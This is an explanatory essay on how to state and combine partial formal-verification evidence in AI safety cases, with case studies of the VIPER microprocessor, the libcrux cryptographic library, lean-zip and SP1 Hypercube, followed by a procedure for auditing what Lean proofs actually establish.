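# How to State and Combine Partial Verification Evidence in AI Safety Cases

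## What a safety case is, and what makes a proof partial

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers also call it an assurance case. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to write them.

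Part of the evidence in a safety case can come from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a formal statement of what the system should do. The proven statement is usually far narrower than what the safety case has to establish. For example, a proof about a neural network in a car may cover one photograph of a stop sign and slight changes in its brightness, while the safety case has to cover the whole car on real roads. A partial guarantee is a proof or bound that holds only for a stated subset of inputs, dimensions, disturbances, properties or components. Anyone who builds or reviews a safety case based on partial guarantees has to know exactly what each guarantee covers.

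### Claim, argument and evidence

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into three elements. The claim states the property the builders want to assure. The evidence is a set of facts about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. It usually does this in steps, where a claim rests on subclaims and each subclaim rests on evidence or further subclaims.

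Engineers who want to show by random testing that software is reliable need a test oracle, which is whatever they use to judge whether the outcome of a test is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) use such an oracle as an example in *Assurance 2.0*. The claim is that the oracle is sound. The evidence is a record of extensive checks of the oracle against the previous version of the software. The argument is a person's reasoned judgement that the record establishes the claim. This claim and two others, that the test procedure is sound and that the engineers tested the actual software, support the larger claim that the whole test process is sound. The three subclaims do not establish the larger claim on their own, because something else might spoil the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side condition that the three subclaims cover every threat, and this condition needs its own evidence.

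No safety case gives certainty. As Rushby points out, the circumstances a system may meet and the ways it may fail are potentially infinite, but people have finite resources to examine them. Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from evidence to claim.

The practice grew out of accidents. According to Rushby, the British nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that the law should set safety goals and leave the methods to those who create the risk. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade,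 though we can't tell from that figure how much of the drop was due to safety cases rather than other changes after the disaster. Early safety cases were narratives. They began to include an explicit argument only in the late 1970s, when British engineers had to assess a reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers and found no good way to fit computers into the narrative.

AI developers took up the idea much later. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the surge of interest to 2024 and note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows the familiar structure, with a section on misaligned models that rests on eight numbered claims, several with numbered subclaims. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety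 documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

Specialists in safety engineering have reservations about AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that these mostly justify a finished model at release, whereas the established practice is to gather evidence from the start of design to decommissioning. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, and that a supplier may update the model that a product relies on after the product's owner has argued that it is safe.

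### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement of one general form:

*For every input x in the set S, property P holds.*

In symbols, a proof shows that ∀x ∈ S: P(f(x)), where f is the function that the system computes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, contrast this with a test, which checks a single input. S commonly has more members than anyone could test, so even a million passed tests would leave the rest of S unexamined. A proof covers every member of S but establishes nothing about inputs outside it.

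The verifier searches for a violation, which is an x in S for which P fails. If it shows that no such x exists, it has proved the property, and it reports "unsat" because the conditions for a violation are unsatisfiable. If it finds such an x, it returns "sat" and the counterexample. If it stops before doing either, the result is undecided.

A property can be true even when a verification method returns "undecided". Vorobyov and Ilyushin show why with a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels, z equals 2x₁ and never exceeds 2, so the property that z is at most 3 holds. Interval bound propagation, the verification method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It calculates that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and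 2, but it doesn't account for their dependence on the same inputs, so it bounds z between −4 and 4. Because the upper bound of 4 is greater than 3, the method can't rule out a violation and returns "undecided".

The remedy is to cut the square of possible inputs into four quarters and run the same method on each. The upper bound on z is then 3 in two quarters and 1 in the other two, which proves the property. Verifiers that keep splitting in this way, a technique called branch and bound, reach a definite answer if they have enough time, but often they don't. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, the problem is NP-complete, and the running time can grow exponentially.

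The scoring of the field's annual contest reflects the differences between the three answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. However, an "unsat" answer is not always a proof. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled points, so its "unsat" answers are closer to a large batch of tests. Its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

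### A stable answer can be a wrong one

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness: a model's answer stays the same for every allowed perturbation of one given input. A perturbation is a defined change to the input, such as added noise. With ε (epsilon) as the largest change allowed, local robustness at x means that

*f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.*

For images, ‖x′ − x‖ often stands for the largest change to any single pixel. The formula does not include the correct answer, so a classifier that answers "3" to every image is locally robust at every image, for every ε. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) likewise defines a robustness certificate as a neighbourhood on which the classifier's predictions are constant.

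Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a stricter definition, which starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and requires the same class throughout the neighbourhood. This rules out an error at the centre but not errors nearby, because a small change can alter what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten "3" into a "5" by changing only 20 pixels, and overly stable models still classified it as a "3".

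Tramèr and colleagues then attacked a model with a proven guarantee. For 87% of the test images, the model provably gave the original image's correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. They altered digits within that limit and asked people to label them. The model agreed with the human labels on 60% of the digits altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even for changes that made a different label correct.

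The researchers constructed these digits to cause errors, so the percentages show that wrong answers exist inside a verified region (the set of inputs for which a property has a proof), but not how often a user would encounter one. That frequency depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. A better measure of distance would not easily eliminate these wrong answers, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure which always respects the true labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

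### The ways in which a guarantee can be partial

A guarantee may leave out many things besides correctness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks that illustrate most of them.

- The guarantee may cover only chosen inputs. A benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, uses 100 images per model, after a filter that removed the images on which an attack succeeded and those that a simple method could already verify.
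- It may cover only chosen dimensions and hold the rest fixed. In a benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts, the robustness properties let between 2 and 16 inputs vary, in networks that take at least 400.
- It may cover only chosen perturbations. The vision transformer benchmark allows each colour value to shift by at most 1/255 of its range, which leaves out a rotated or blurred picture.
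- It may cover only chosen properties. For a network that predicts settings for a power grid, the benchmark checks four kinds of physical and operating limit, and leaves open whether the settings are anywhere near optimal.
- It may cover one component. The competition verifies a network's output in isolation; whether a car with that network as its controller keeps a safe distance is a separate problem.
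- It may cover a bounded number of steps. A tool that does analyse the car and its controller together shows that the distance stays safe over some time horizon, and nothing about the moment after.
- It may concern a mathematical model in place of the real system. One benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor drone replaces the physics of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate it.
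- It may hold only with high probability. The verifier NNV has a statistical method that copes with larger networks and offers probabilistic guarantees only.

A single result usually has several of these limits. A proof from the vision transformer benchmark covers one image from a filtered set of 100, one kind of noise and one property. The benchmark's designers made the network shallow and narrow so that verifiers might succeed, and it classifies only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

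Even a verifier that works on the very network that will run may be analyzing a model of the system, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. To allow for rounding, the competition before 2026 accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that, as a result, one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and in principle both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules check a counterexample's inputs exactly, but the verdict on a case extremely close to the boundary can still depend on the numerical details of the run.

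The limits on components matter most to those who build on someone else's model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, studied a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The company would benefit from a safety case for the model, which it could include as one part of its own safety case, but Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available.

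### Overclaiming

The scope of a guarantee is everything that limits it: the version of the system, the property, the set of inputs and the assumptions. Overclaiming means making a claim whose scope is wider than the scope of its evidence, for instance by leaving out one of these limits. The limits themselves do not make a guarantee defective.

Suppose a proof establishes property P for every input in S. The proof supports the claim that property P′ holds for every input in S′ if S′ lies inside S, P implies P′, the system is the version the proof describes, and the proof's assumptions hold where the system runs. If the proof shows only that a classifier's output is stable near certain images, it does not support "The classifier is correct near these images", because a stable output can be wrong. "The classifier is robust" goes beyond a proof that covers a hundred images, because the claim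 also applies to other inputs.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's test oracle example, the evidence is for the wrong version of the software. It is extensive, but it comes from the previous release, and they suppose that the requirements have since changed "a little". The old checks show nothing about how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so without further information Bloomfield and Rushby give the evidence no weight.

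An overclaim can still be true. The oracle may work perfectly on the new release, and further evidence may show that it does. The claim is an overclaim because the evidence offered for it would look the same if the claim were false. People can overclaim in good faith, for example by shortening "proved for these inputs, under these assumptions" to "proved" in a summary. The dispute over VIPER, a British microprocessor of the 1980s, was about how much of the chip its proofs covered.

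## Three cases in which a limited proof was taken for a broad one

VIPER is one of three well-documented cases in which people treated a limited proof as a broad one. The other two cases are from 2026 and involve a cryptographic library and a file-compression program.

### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER, a microprocessor for systems in which an error could kill people. It had a small instruction set, did not permit interrupts, and stopped whenever it detected an error. These restrictions also made the design easier to analyse mathematically, and its designers, John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw, intended from the start to verify it formally.

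By 1987 public descriptions treated the verification as complete. Cullyer and Pygott wrote in an engineering journal that mathematical methods had been used to prove that the gate-level circuits conform to the top-level specification. Promotional material called VIPER the first microprocessor on the market with both a mathematical specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, reports that a defence minister expected VIPER to go into critical defence equipment from the early 1990s.

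RSRE had contracted the formal proofs to the University of Cambridge, where Avra Cohn worked on them with HOL, a program that builds a proof from elementary steps of logic. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn traces the promotional sentence to a brochure from Charter Technologies, which marketed development tools for the chip, and to the registration form for a symposium at RSRE itself.

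The designers had described VIPER at four levels, from the most abstract to the most concrete:

- The top level treats each instruction as a single step. One function takes the contents of the memory and registers and returns their new contents.
- The major-state level divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it or reading from memory.
- The block level describes the parts of the processor, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), and how they connect.
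- The gate level is the circuit design from which the manufacturers made the chips.

Proving that the VIPER microprocessor's gates implement its top-level specification requires an unbroken chain of proofs between the two. Brock and Hunt (1991) examined every link in that chain for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

| Link | Attempt | Result |
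|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state level | Cullyer's proof by hand, then Cohn's proof in HOL | Cohn finished the proof |
| Major-state level to block level | None | No proof |
| Top level directly to block level | Cohn's analysis in HOL | Unfinished |
| Block level to gate level | RSRE's simulation | No proof |

Cohn's finished proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. However, both levels in the proof represented the ALU by the same expression, so the proof did not depend on how the chip adds or compares numbers. The plan to continue down from the major-state level was then abandoned for technical reasons, and Cohn tried to link the top level directly to the block level instead. As a result, the only finished proof was not part of any chain that led to the gates. The title of Cohn (1987), *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor: the first level*,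 is easy to turn into an overclaim by dropping the subtitle, and the abstract limits the proof to the two most abstract levels.

For the block level, Cohn worked out what the design does with every type of instruction. She did not prove that these results match the top level, because resources were limited, HOL had no theory of bit strings, and the comparison might have required the designers' knowledge of the chip. She gave the results to the designers, who read them and found no obvious errors.

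RSRE compared the block-level and gate-level descriptions of a circuit using a method it called intelligent exhaustion, which simulates both descriptions on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If one input of an AND gate is low, the output is low whatever the other input is, so a test pattern that leaves the other input "unknown" covers two cases at once. If the patterns together cover every possible input, the method is as good as trying them all. RSRE used more than 6,000 patterns and found errors that ordinary simulation would probably have missed, but nobody proved that the patterns covered every case. The 32-bit ALU was too large for the method, so RSRE simulated it as eight 4-bit slices and relied on conventional engineering arguments for the whole.

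Even a complete chain would not have covered some of VIPER's safety features, because the top-level specification did not describe what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond in time. The specification also defined addition only as an operation on bit strings, so, as Brock and Hunt point out, a programmer could not have used it to prove that a VIPER program correctly adds two signed integers.

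Cohn was the first to set out these limits in detail. She insisted that a system should never be called "verified" without naming the levels of description that the proof connects, and that the claim should include any assumptions about normal operation. She also argued that proofs can only be about written descriptions of a chip or a designer's intention, not the physical chip or the intention itself. Her own work had shown that such descriptions can contain errors. The major-state specification checked whether the previous instruction was illegal instead of checking the new one. This error invalidated Cullyer's hand proof but did not appear in the chips. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines in her first formal version of the block diagram, and derived plausible results from it before she noticed.

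Brock and Hunt also examined the advertised claim and concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They accepted that RSRE had verified it in the traditional engineering sense, through extensive simulation and informal checks. Hunt had verified a processor of his own, the FM8501, and the review compares VIPER with the FM8501's successor throughout, but its main finding matches that of the person who did the VIPER proofs.

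Kershaw, the project leader, replied in a foreword to the review. Informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips had made him confident that the design was correct, but he agreed that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device. He added that in August 1989 RSRE had repeated the low-level checks on a newer version, VIPER 1A, with a better method. These checks confirmed the whole design except for the comparators, which had too many inputs to analyse.

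Charter Technologies sued the Ministry of Defence, but Charter went bankrupt before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on what "proof" meant in the claims about VIPER. Hansard's *Viper Microprocessor* (1991) records that in June 1991 the MP Tam Dalyell asked about the consequences of the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability and about its dealings with Charter. The minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer.

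In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) concluded that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Pygott called his 1985 report on the simulation method a "Formal Proof of Correspondence", while Cohn reserved the word "proof" for a sequence of valid inference steps in an explicit logic.

### libcrux and "verification theatre"

libcrux is an open-source cryptographic library in the programming language Rust. Its developer is the company Cryspen, which some sources call CE Labs. The library includes two algorithms that should withstand attacks by quantum computers: ML-KEM, with which two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Cryspen also maintains hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key.

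Cryspen advertised libcrux as "formally verified" and as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). The proofs covered only part of the library. Cryspen's developers translate Rust code into the language F\*, state what the code should do, and use an automated solver to check that it does. They can also tell F\* to "admit" a module, which means accepting its claims without checking them. For ML-DSA, the build files list 27 modules for verification, including basic arithmetic and encoding. They admit the rest, including the top-level code that creates and checks signatures.

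The first widely noticed fault in libcrux was in unverified code. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that the library produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. On processors without a certain instruction, it used substitute code that passed on the wrong arguments.

In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software began publishing reports of further faults. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" to mean the gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has actually verified.

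The faults in unverified code include a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In hpke-rs, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reused numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker recover the messages.

Another fault was in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. The standard requires this code to reject a signature if any number in a certain list reaches the limit γ₁ − β. For the smallest version of the algorithm, γ₁ is 131,072 and β is 78, so the limit is 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) shows that libcrux instead used 2γ₁ − β, which is 262,066. A signature cannot encode a number larger than 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. A malicious signer could have produced signatures that libcrux would accept but every correct program would reject.

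Cryspen responded on 12 February 2026, a week after the first accusations. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026), the company's chief research scientist, wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He added that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, and that users must also trust the Rust compiler, the translation tool and F\* itself. He cited HACL\*, an older library that he helped to build. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but most of the reported bugs were in the unverified supporting code, which had about 1,800 lines compared with 245,000 lines of verified code.

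By Kobeissi's count, every fault he had published before that reply was in unverified code. All four faults in specifications and proofs were published after it, as were the two in the ML-DSA signature check. In March, also after the reply, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reported a set of findings on Cryspen's software for secure internet connections.

Three of the four faults in specifications and proofs appeared on the same day as the reply, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). One is a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits, and the receiver expands a compressed number x again. The two formulas, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, are:

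*Standard: ⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋*

*Cryspen's specification: ⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2^d⌋*

For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. The specification uses the constant 1664, which someone apparently copied from the formula for compression, where it is correct. The specification of ML-KEM encryption also left out a required transformation. In the third case, a lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. A week later, Symbolic Software reported another fault in ML-DSA, where the specification of multiplication computed x · x instead of x · y.

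None of these four faults made the running code compute a wrong result. The Rust code for ML-KEM used the right constant and included the transformation, and processors multiply correctly even if a specification is wrong. A separate test supports this for ML-KEM. *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2* reports about 181 million comparisons between five libraries, including libcrux, with no disagreements. In *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 3*, the same author cautions that this figure does not show how much of each library's code the tests reached.

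F\* reported no error in the false lemma because it never checked it. By default, the build settings accepted slow modules without fully checking them, and the lemma was in one of them. Cryspen's documentation listed "yes" under "correctness" for that module, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "lax", which means that F\* had not fully checked it. Bhargavan had written that all of the code must be verified again whenever any of it changes, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that enabled checking of slow modules.

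Whether Bhargavan's statement was right depends on what counts as verified code. If verified code means code whose proofs F\* has checked, Kobeissi has not refuted the statement, since the ML-KEM faults survived only because the relevant proofs had not been run. But Bhargavan counted wrong specifications among the bugs of HACL\*, and anyone who relied on Cryspen's documentation would have thought the module with the false lemma was verified.

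The multiplication fault is harder to assess. It concerns axioms, which F\* accepts without proof even when every check runs. The axioms describe multiplication correctly, but they contradict the underlying definition, which does not, and in principle any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Symbolic Software's conclusion that every proof built on them is worthless seems to overstate the practical effect, because the settings hid the faulty definition from the solver, which used only the axioms.

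Kobeissi sorts the faults into five types. They appear in a summary of his paper by a security firm, Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*:

- Processor-specific instructions behave differently from the model in the proof, as in the fault that Valsorda found.
- Higher-level code uses a verified component but omits a required check or mishandles an error.
- A specification is consistent but lacks a rule that real uses need. For example, some cryptocurrencies require that each signature have only one valid form.
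- The code that joins verified components has a mistake, such as steps in the wrong order or the wrong variable.
- The specification or the proof is itself wrong.

Kobeissi found the same five types in AWS-LC, Amazon Web Services' cryptographic library, but judged that Amazon manages them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon says openly that it has verified only portions of its library, checks the proofs automatically after every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. Amazon's own publications are similarly specific. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* claims proofs for two named algorithms. *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) lists each algorithm with the processor family and the verification tool, and labels a part of the process "assumed".

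Kobeissi has a commercial interest in this field. His firm publishes hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs, and offers a testing tool based on faults from its audits (Symbolic Software, *Crucible*, 2026). His headline about bugs in "verified code" is also loose, because in two of the three cases the code was right and the specification was wrong. Still, his posts quote the exact lines at fault, so anyone can check them, and Cryspen acted on several. In its security advisory of 12 February, reproduced in the GitHub Advisory Database (2026), the company credits him as the first to report two of the issues it fixed, and on 4 March it corrected both faults in the ML-DSA signature check. By then, Bhargavan had announced that Cryspen was revising its website and documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely. In July 2026 RustSec, a database of security problems in Rust software, listed two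 more faults in a libcrux component for encryption.

### lean-zip

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can write a program in it and prove theorems about that program. In 2026 ten AI agents used Lean to write lean-zip, a new version of the widely used compression library zlib, and to prove it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* sums up the public claim as "verified as correct end to end" and quotes one of the main theorems, which in simplified notation is:

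*decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for all data of less than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte).*

This round-trip theorem covers far more inputs than anyone could test, but a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it too. It does not restrict what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file that the compressor would never have produced. The agents also proved theorems about parts of the compression method, but none about the archive parser, the code that reads the headers of a ZIP file and extracts its contents.

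The article describes a test of the library by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to detect crashes and memory errors. The theorems and documentation were first removed so that the AI agent running the test, a Claude model, would not give up early on code it believed to be free of bugs. Sixteen fuzzers completed more than 105 million runs in about 19 hours and found two faults.

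One fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the stated length of a file's content is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum comes to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when the article appeared.

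The other fault was in the archive parser. It tried to allocate as much memory as a file's header stated, without checking that size, so a tiny file could crash the program. The standard unzip tool first compares the stated size with the actual file.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. This is good evidence about that code, but it isn't clear how much the proofs contributed to the result. Lean's type system rules out many memory errors in any program, and the Claude model itself attributed the clean result to the type system. Fuzzing of this kind also looks for crashes and corrupted memory, so it would tend to miss a decompressor that returned the wrong data without causing either. The round-trip theorem rules out that error for files compressed by lean-zip itself.

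The article's title, "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug", misleads in the opposite direction from the original announcement. It suggests that the proof failed, but the article concludes that both faults were outside what the proofs cover. Someone who read only the title might wrongly decide that such proofs are worth little. The article compares this result to a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler. That study found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

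### Wording, specification and boundary

Proof checkers can have faults, but none caused the problems in these three cases. Nobody found a wrong inference in a proof that HOL, F\* or Lean had checked. The people closest to the proofs tended to describe them accurately. Cohn named the levels her proof covered, and Bhargavan listed what users must trust. The broad claims appeared mostly in advertisements, status tables and headlines.

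The three cases needed different remedies. The main fault in the VIPER case was the wording of the claim. RSRE could have made it true by describing Cohn's proof as a link between the top level and the major-state level, and the simulation as simulation. More careful wording would not have been enough for libcrux. "The code matches our specification" would still have misled users if the specification gave 832 where the standard gives 0, and the only way to find such an error is to compare the specification with the standard. The lean-zip theorem needed no correction, but its users needed to know that it did not cover the archive parser or the runtime.

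*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) presented proofs about the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. AI agents at Google DeepMind generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, and Lean checked them. A reader still has to trust or inspect the specifications and descriptions of the processor's behaviour on which the proofs rest, which run to about 26,000 lines. A mistake in those lines could make the claim about Signal false even though every proof is valid.

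## How to find out what has been proved

An announcement is a poor guide to what a proof establishes, and the theorem itself can be hard to read. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, needed about a week to understand the main theorem about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, well enough to lecture on it. Most people who review safety cases have less training than Pierce and more theorems to read, so a fixed procedure helps:

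1. List the theorems, and match each part of the claim to one of them.
2. List each theorem's hypotheses and axioms. A hypothesis is a condition that one theorem assumes and does not prove. An axiom is a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof and that any theorem can use.
3. Look for unfinished steps.
4. Test whether the hypotheses can all be true at once.
5. Compare the specification with its source, such as a published standard.
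6. Pin the versions of the system, the specification and the tools.
7. Run ordinary tests against the claim.

In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) carried out or recommended all of these steps for one project. In October 2025 the company Succinct announced that 62 processor instructions in its software SP1 Hypercube were formally verified. In May 2026 Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, counted complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

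### SP1 Hypercube

SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces a cryptographic certificate, which lets others check that the program ran correctly without running it again. The programs use RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. SP1 records each instruction it executes as a row of numbers, and equations called constraints determine which rows are acceptable. If the constraints allowed a wrong row, someone could obtain a valid certificate for a false result.

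Succinct and the security firm Nethermind used Lean to compare these constraints with the official RISC-V specification. In words, their theorem about the addition instruction, ADD, is:

*If a row satisfies the constraints, records a real instruction and matches the machine's state s, then SP1's ADD changes s exactly as the standard's ADD does.*

This property, that SP1 accepts only correct steps, is called soundness. The theorems do not cover completeness, the separate property that SP1 can handle every correct step. But Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* claimed "correctness" for the 62 instructions, which suggests both. The company did disclose many assumptions, and said that it had not yet proved anything about memory consistency. Each theorem also covers only one step of a program.

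The eleven instructions that Gunton did not count fall into six groups:

| Instructions | What they do | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| SLTI | Compares a register with a constant | Contradictory hypotheses |
| JALR | Jumps to a computed address | A hypothesis excludes valid inputs |
| LUI, AUIPC | Build large constants and addresses | No theorem |
| LB, LBU | Load one byte from memory | Right specification, unfinished proof |
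| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | Load two or four bytes | Wrong specification, unfinished proof |
| LD | Loads eight bytes | No theorem |

Nethermind was responsible for the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, and 40 of its proofs were good. Succinct did the other 21 itself, and 11 of those proofs were good.

### Theorems, hypotheses and unfinished steps

A reader can find three of the eleven gaps just by listing the theorem names. Succinct named LUI, AUIPC and LD as verified, but its files for those instructions contain only constraints or definitions, and no theorems.

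Published mathematics can have the same gap. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but readers could easily assume it did.

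The SP1 proofs use four axioms of their own. One states that a memory-protection feature of SP1 is off. If the feature is on, the constraints no longer force SP1 to check that each instruction belongs to the loaded program. A safety case that relies on these proofs must therefore state that the feature is off, and someone must make sure it stays off. Two more state that a check of memory permissions always succeeds. The RISC-V standard supports this for a machine as simple as SP1, but the check contains a loop that exceeds Lean's limits, so the developers assumed the result. The fourth turns off an optional interface that SP1 does not need.

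The hypothesis that mattered most concerned JALR, an instruction that adds a constant to the number in a register and jumps to the resulting address. Under the standard, the processor must set the last binary digit of the sum to zero before jumping, so a sum of 1001 leads to address 1000. SP1 skipped this step and rejected the valid instruction because 1001 is not divisible by 4. The theorem about JALR assumes that the uncorrected sum is divisible by 4, so it covers none of the inputs that SP1 handled wrongly.

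The developers had written next to this hypothesis that they could prove it from the constraints of a newer version of SP1. An auditor who reads such a note should still check whether the hypothesis excludes any input that the standard allows.

It is debatable whether JALR belongs among the failures. Gunton leaves it out of the 51 but accepts that the fault was outside the scope of the proofs, because SP1 rejected valid inputs rather than accepting invalid ones. If Succinct had claimed only soundness, there would be a fair case for counting JALR as the 52nd instruction, but its proof does not support a claim of correctness.

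Some assumptions do not appear in any list because they are part of the mathematical model. In 2012 the seL4 team finished a proof that the kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between separate parts of a system. The team warned that the proof might still hold if a processor had extra registers that the kernel never reads, even though information could leak through them. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor type for which the team had verified seL4. The kernel did not clear a small piece of the processor's state when it switched between programs, and the model did not include that piece.

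Unfinished steps are easier to find. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and the editor still shows marks of success beside a later theorem that relies on the missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. A missing proof appears in that list as "sorryAx". The command would have shown that six of SP1's load theorems depended on unfinished lemmas about sign extension, which widens a small number to 64 bits while keeping its sign.

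### Contradictory hypotheses

A theorem of the form "if A and B, then C" is false only if A and B can hold without C. If A and B can never hold together, the theorem is therefore true whatever C is, and logicians call it vacuous. For example, "every even number that is also odd is greater than a million" is true, but we learn nothing about any number from it.

SP1's theorem about SLTI was vacuous because of a copying error. Lean lets users declare a hypothesis once for a group of theorems and adds it to them automatically. The SLTI file contained a declaration copied from a related instruction, SLTU, that required column 31 of the row to contain 0, while the SLTI theorem required column 31 to contain 1. No row can meet both requirements, so the proof Lean accepted would have worked even if SP1 had computed SLTI wrongly.

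The list of axioms does not show this fault, because the proof has no missing steps and needs no extra axiom. Reading the theorem in the source file might not show it either, because the copied hypothesis was 50 lines further up. Auditors should work from the full statement that Lean prints, which includes every hypothesis Lean has added.

An auditor can test for contradictory hypotheses by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from them alone. If it succeeds, the theorem is empty. If it fails, a contradiction may still exist but be hard to find. A more conclusive test is to produce one example that satisfies every hypothesis, ideally a row from a real run of the instruction. For SLTI, this attempt would have failed at column 31. Axioms need the same test, since a contradiction among them affects every theorem that uses them, as with the multiplication axioms in libcrux.

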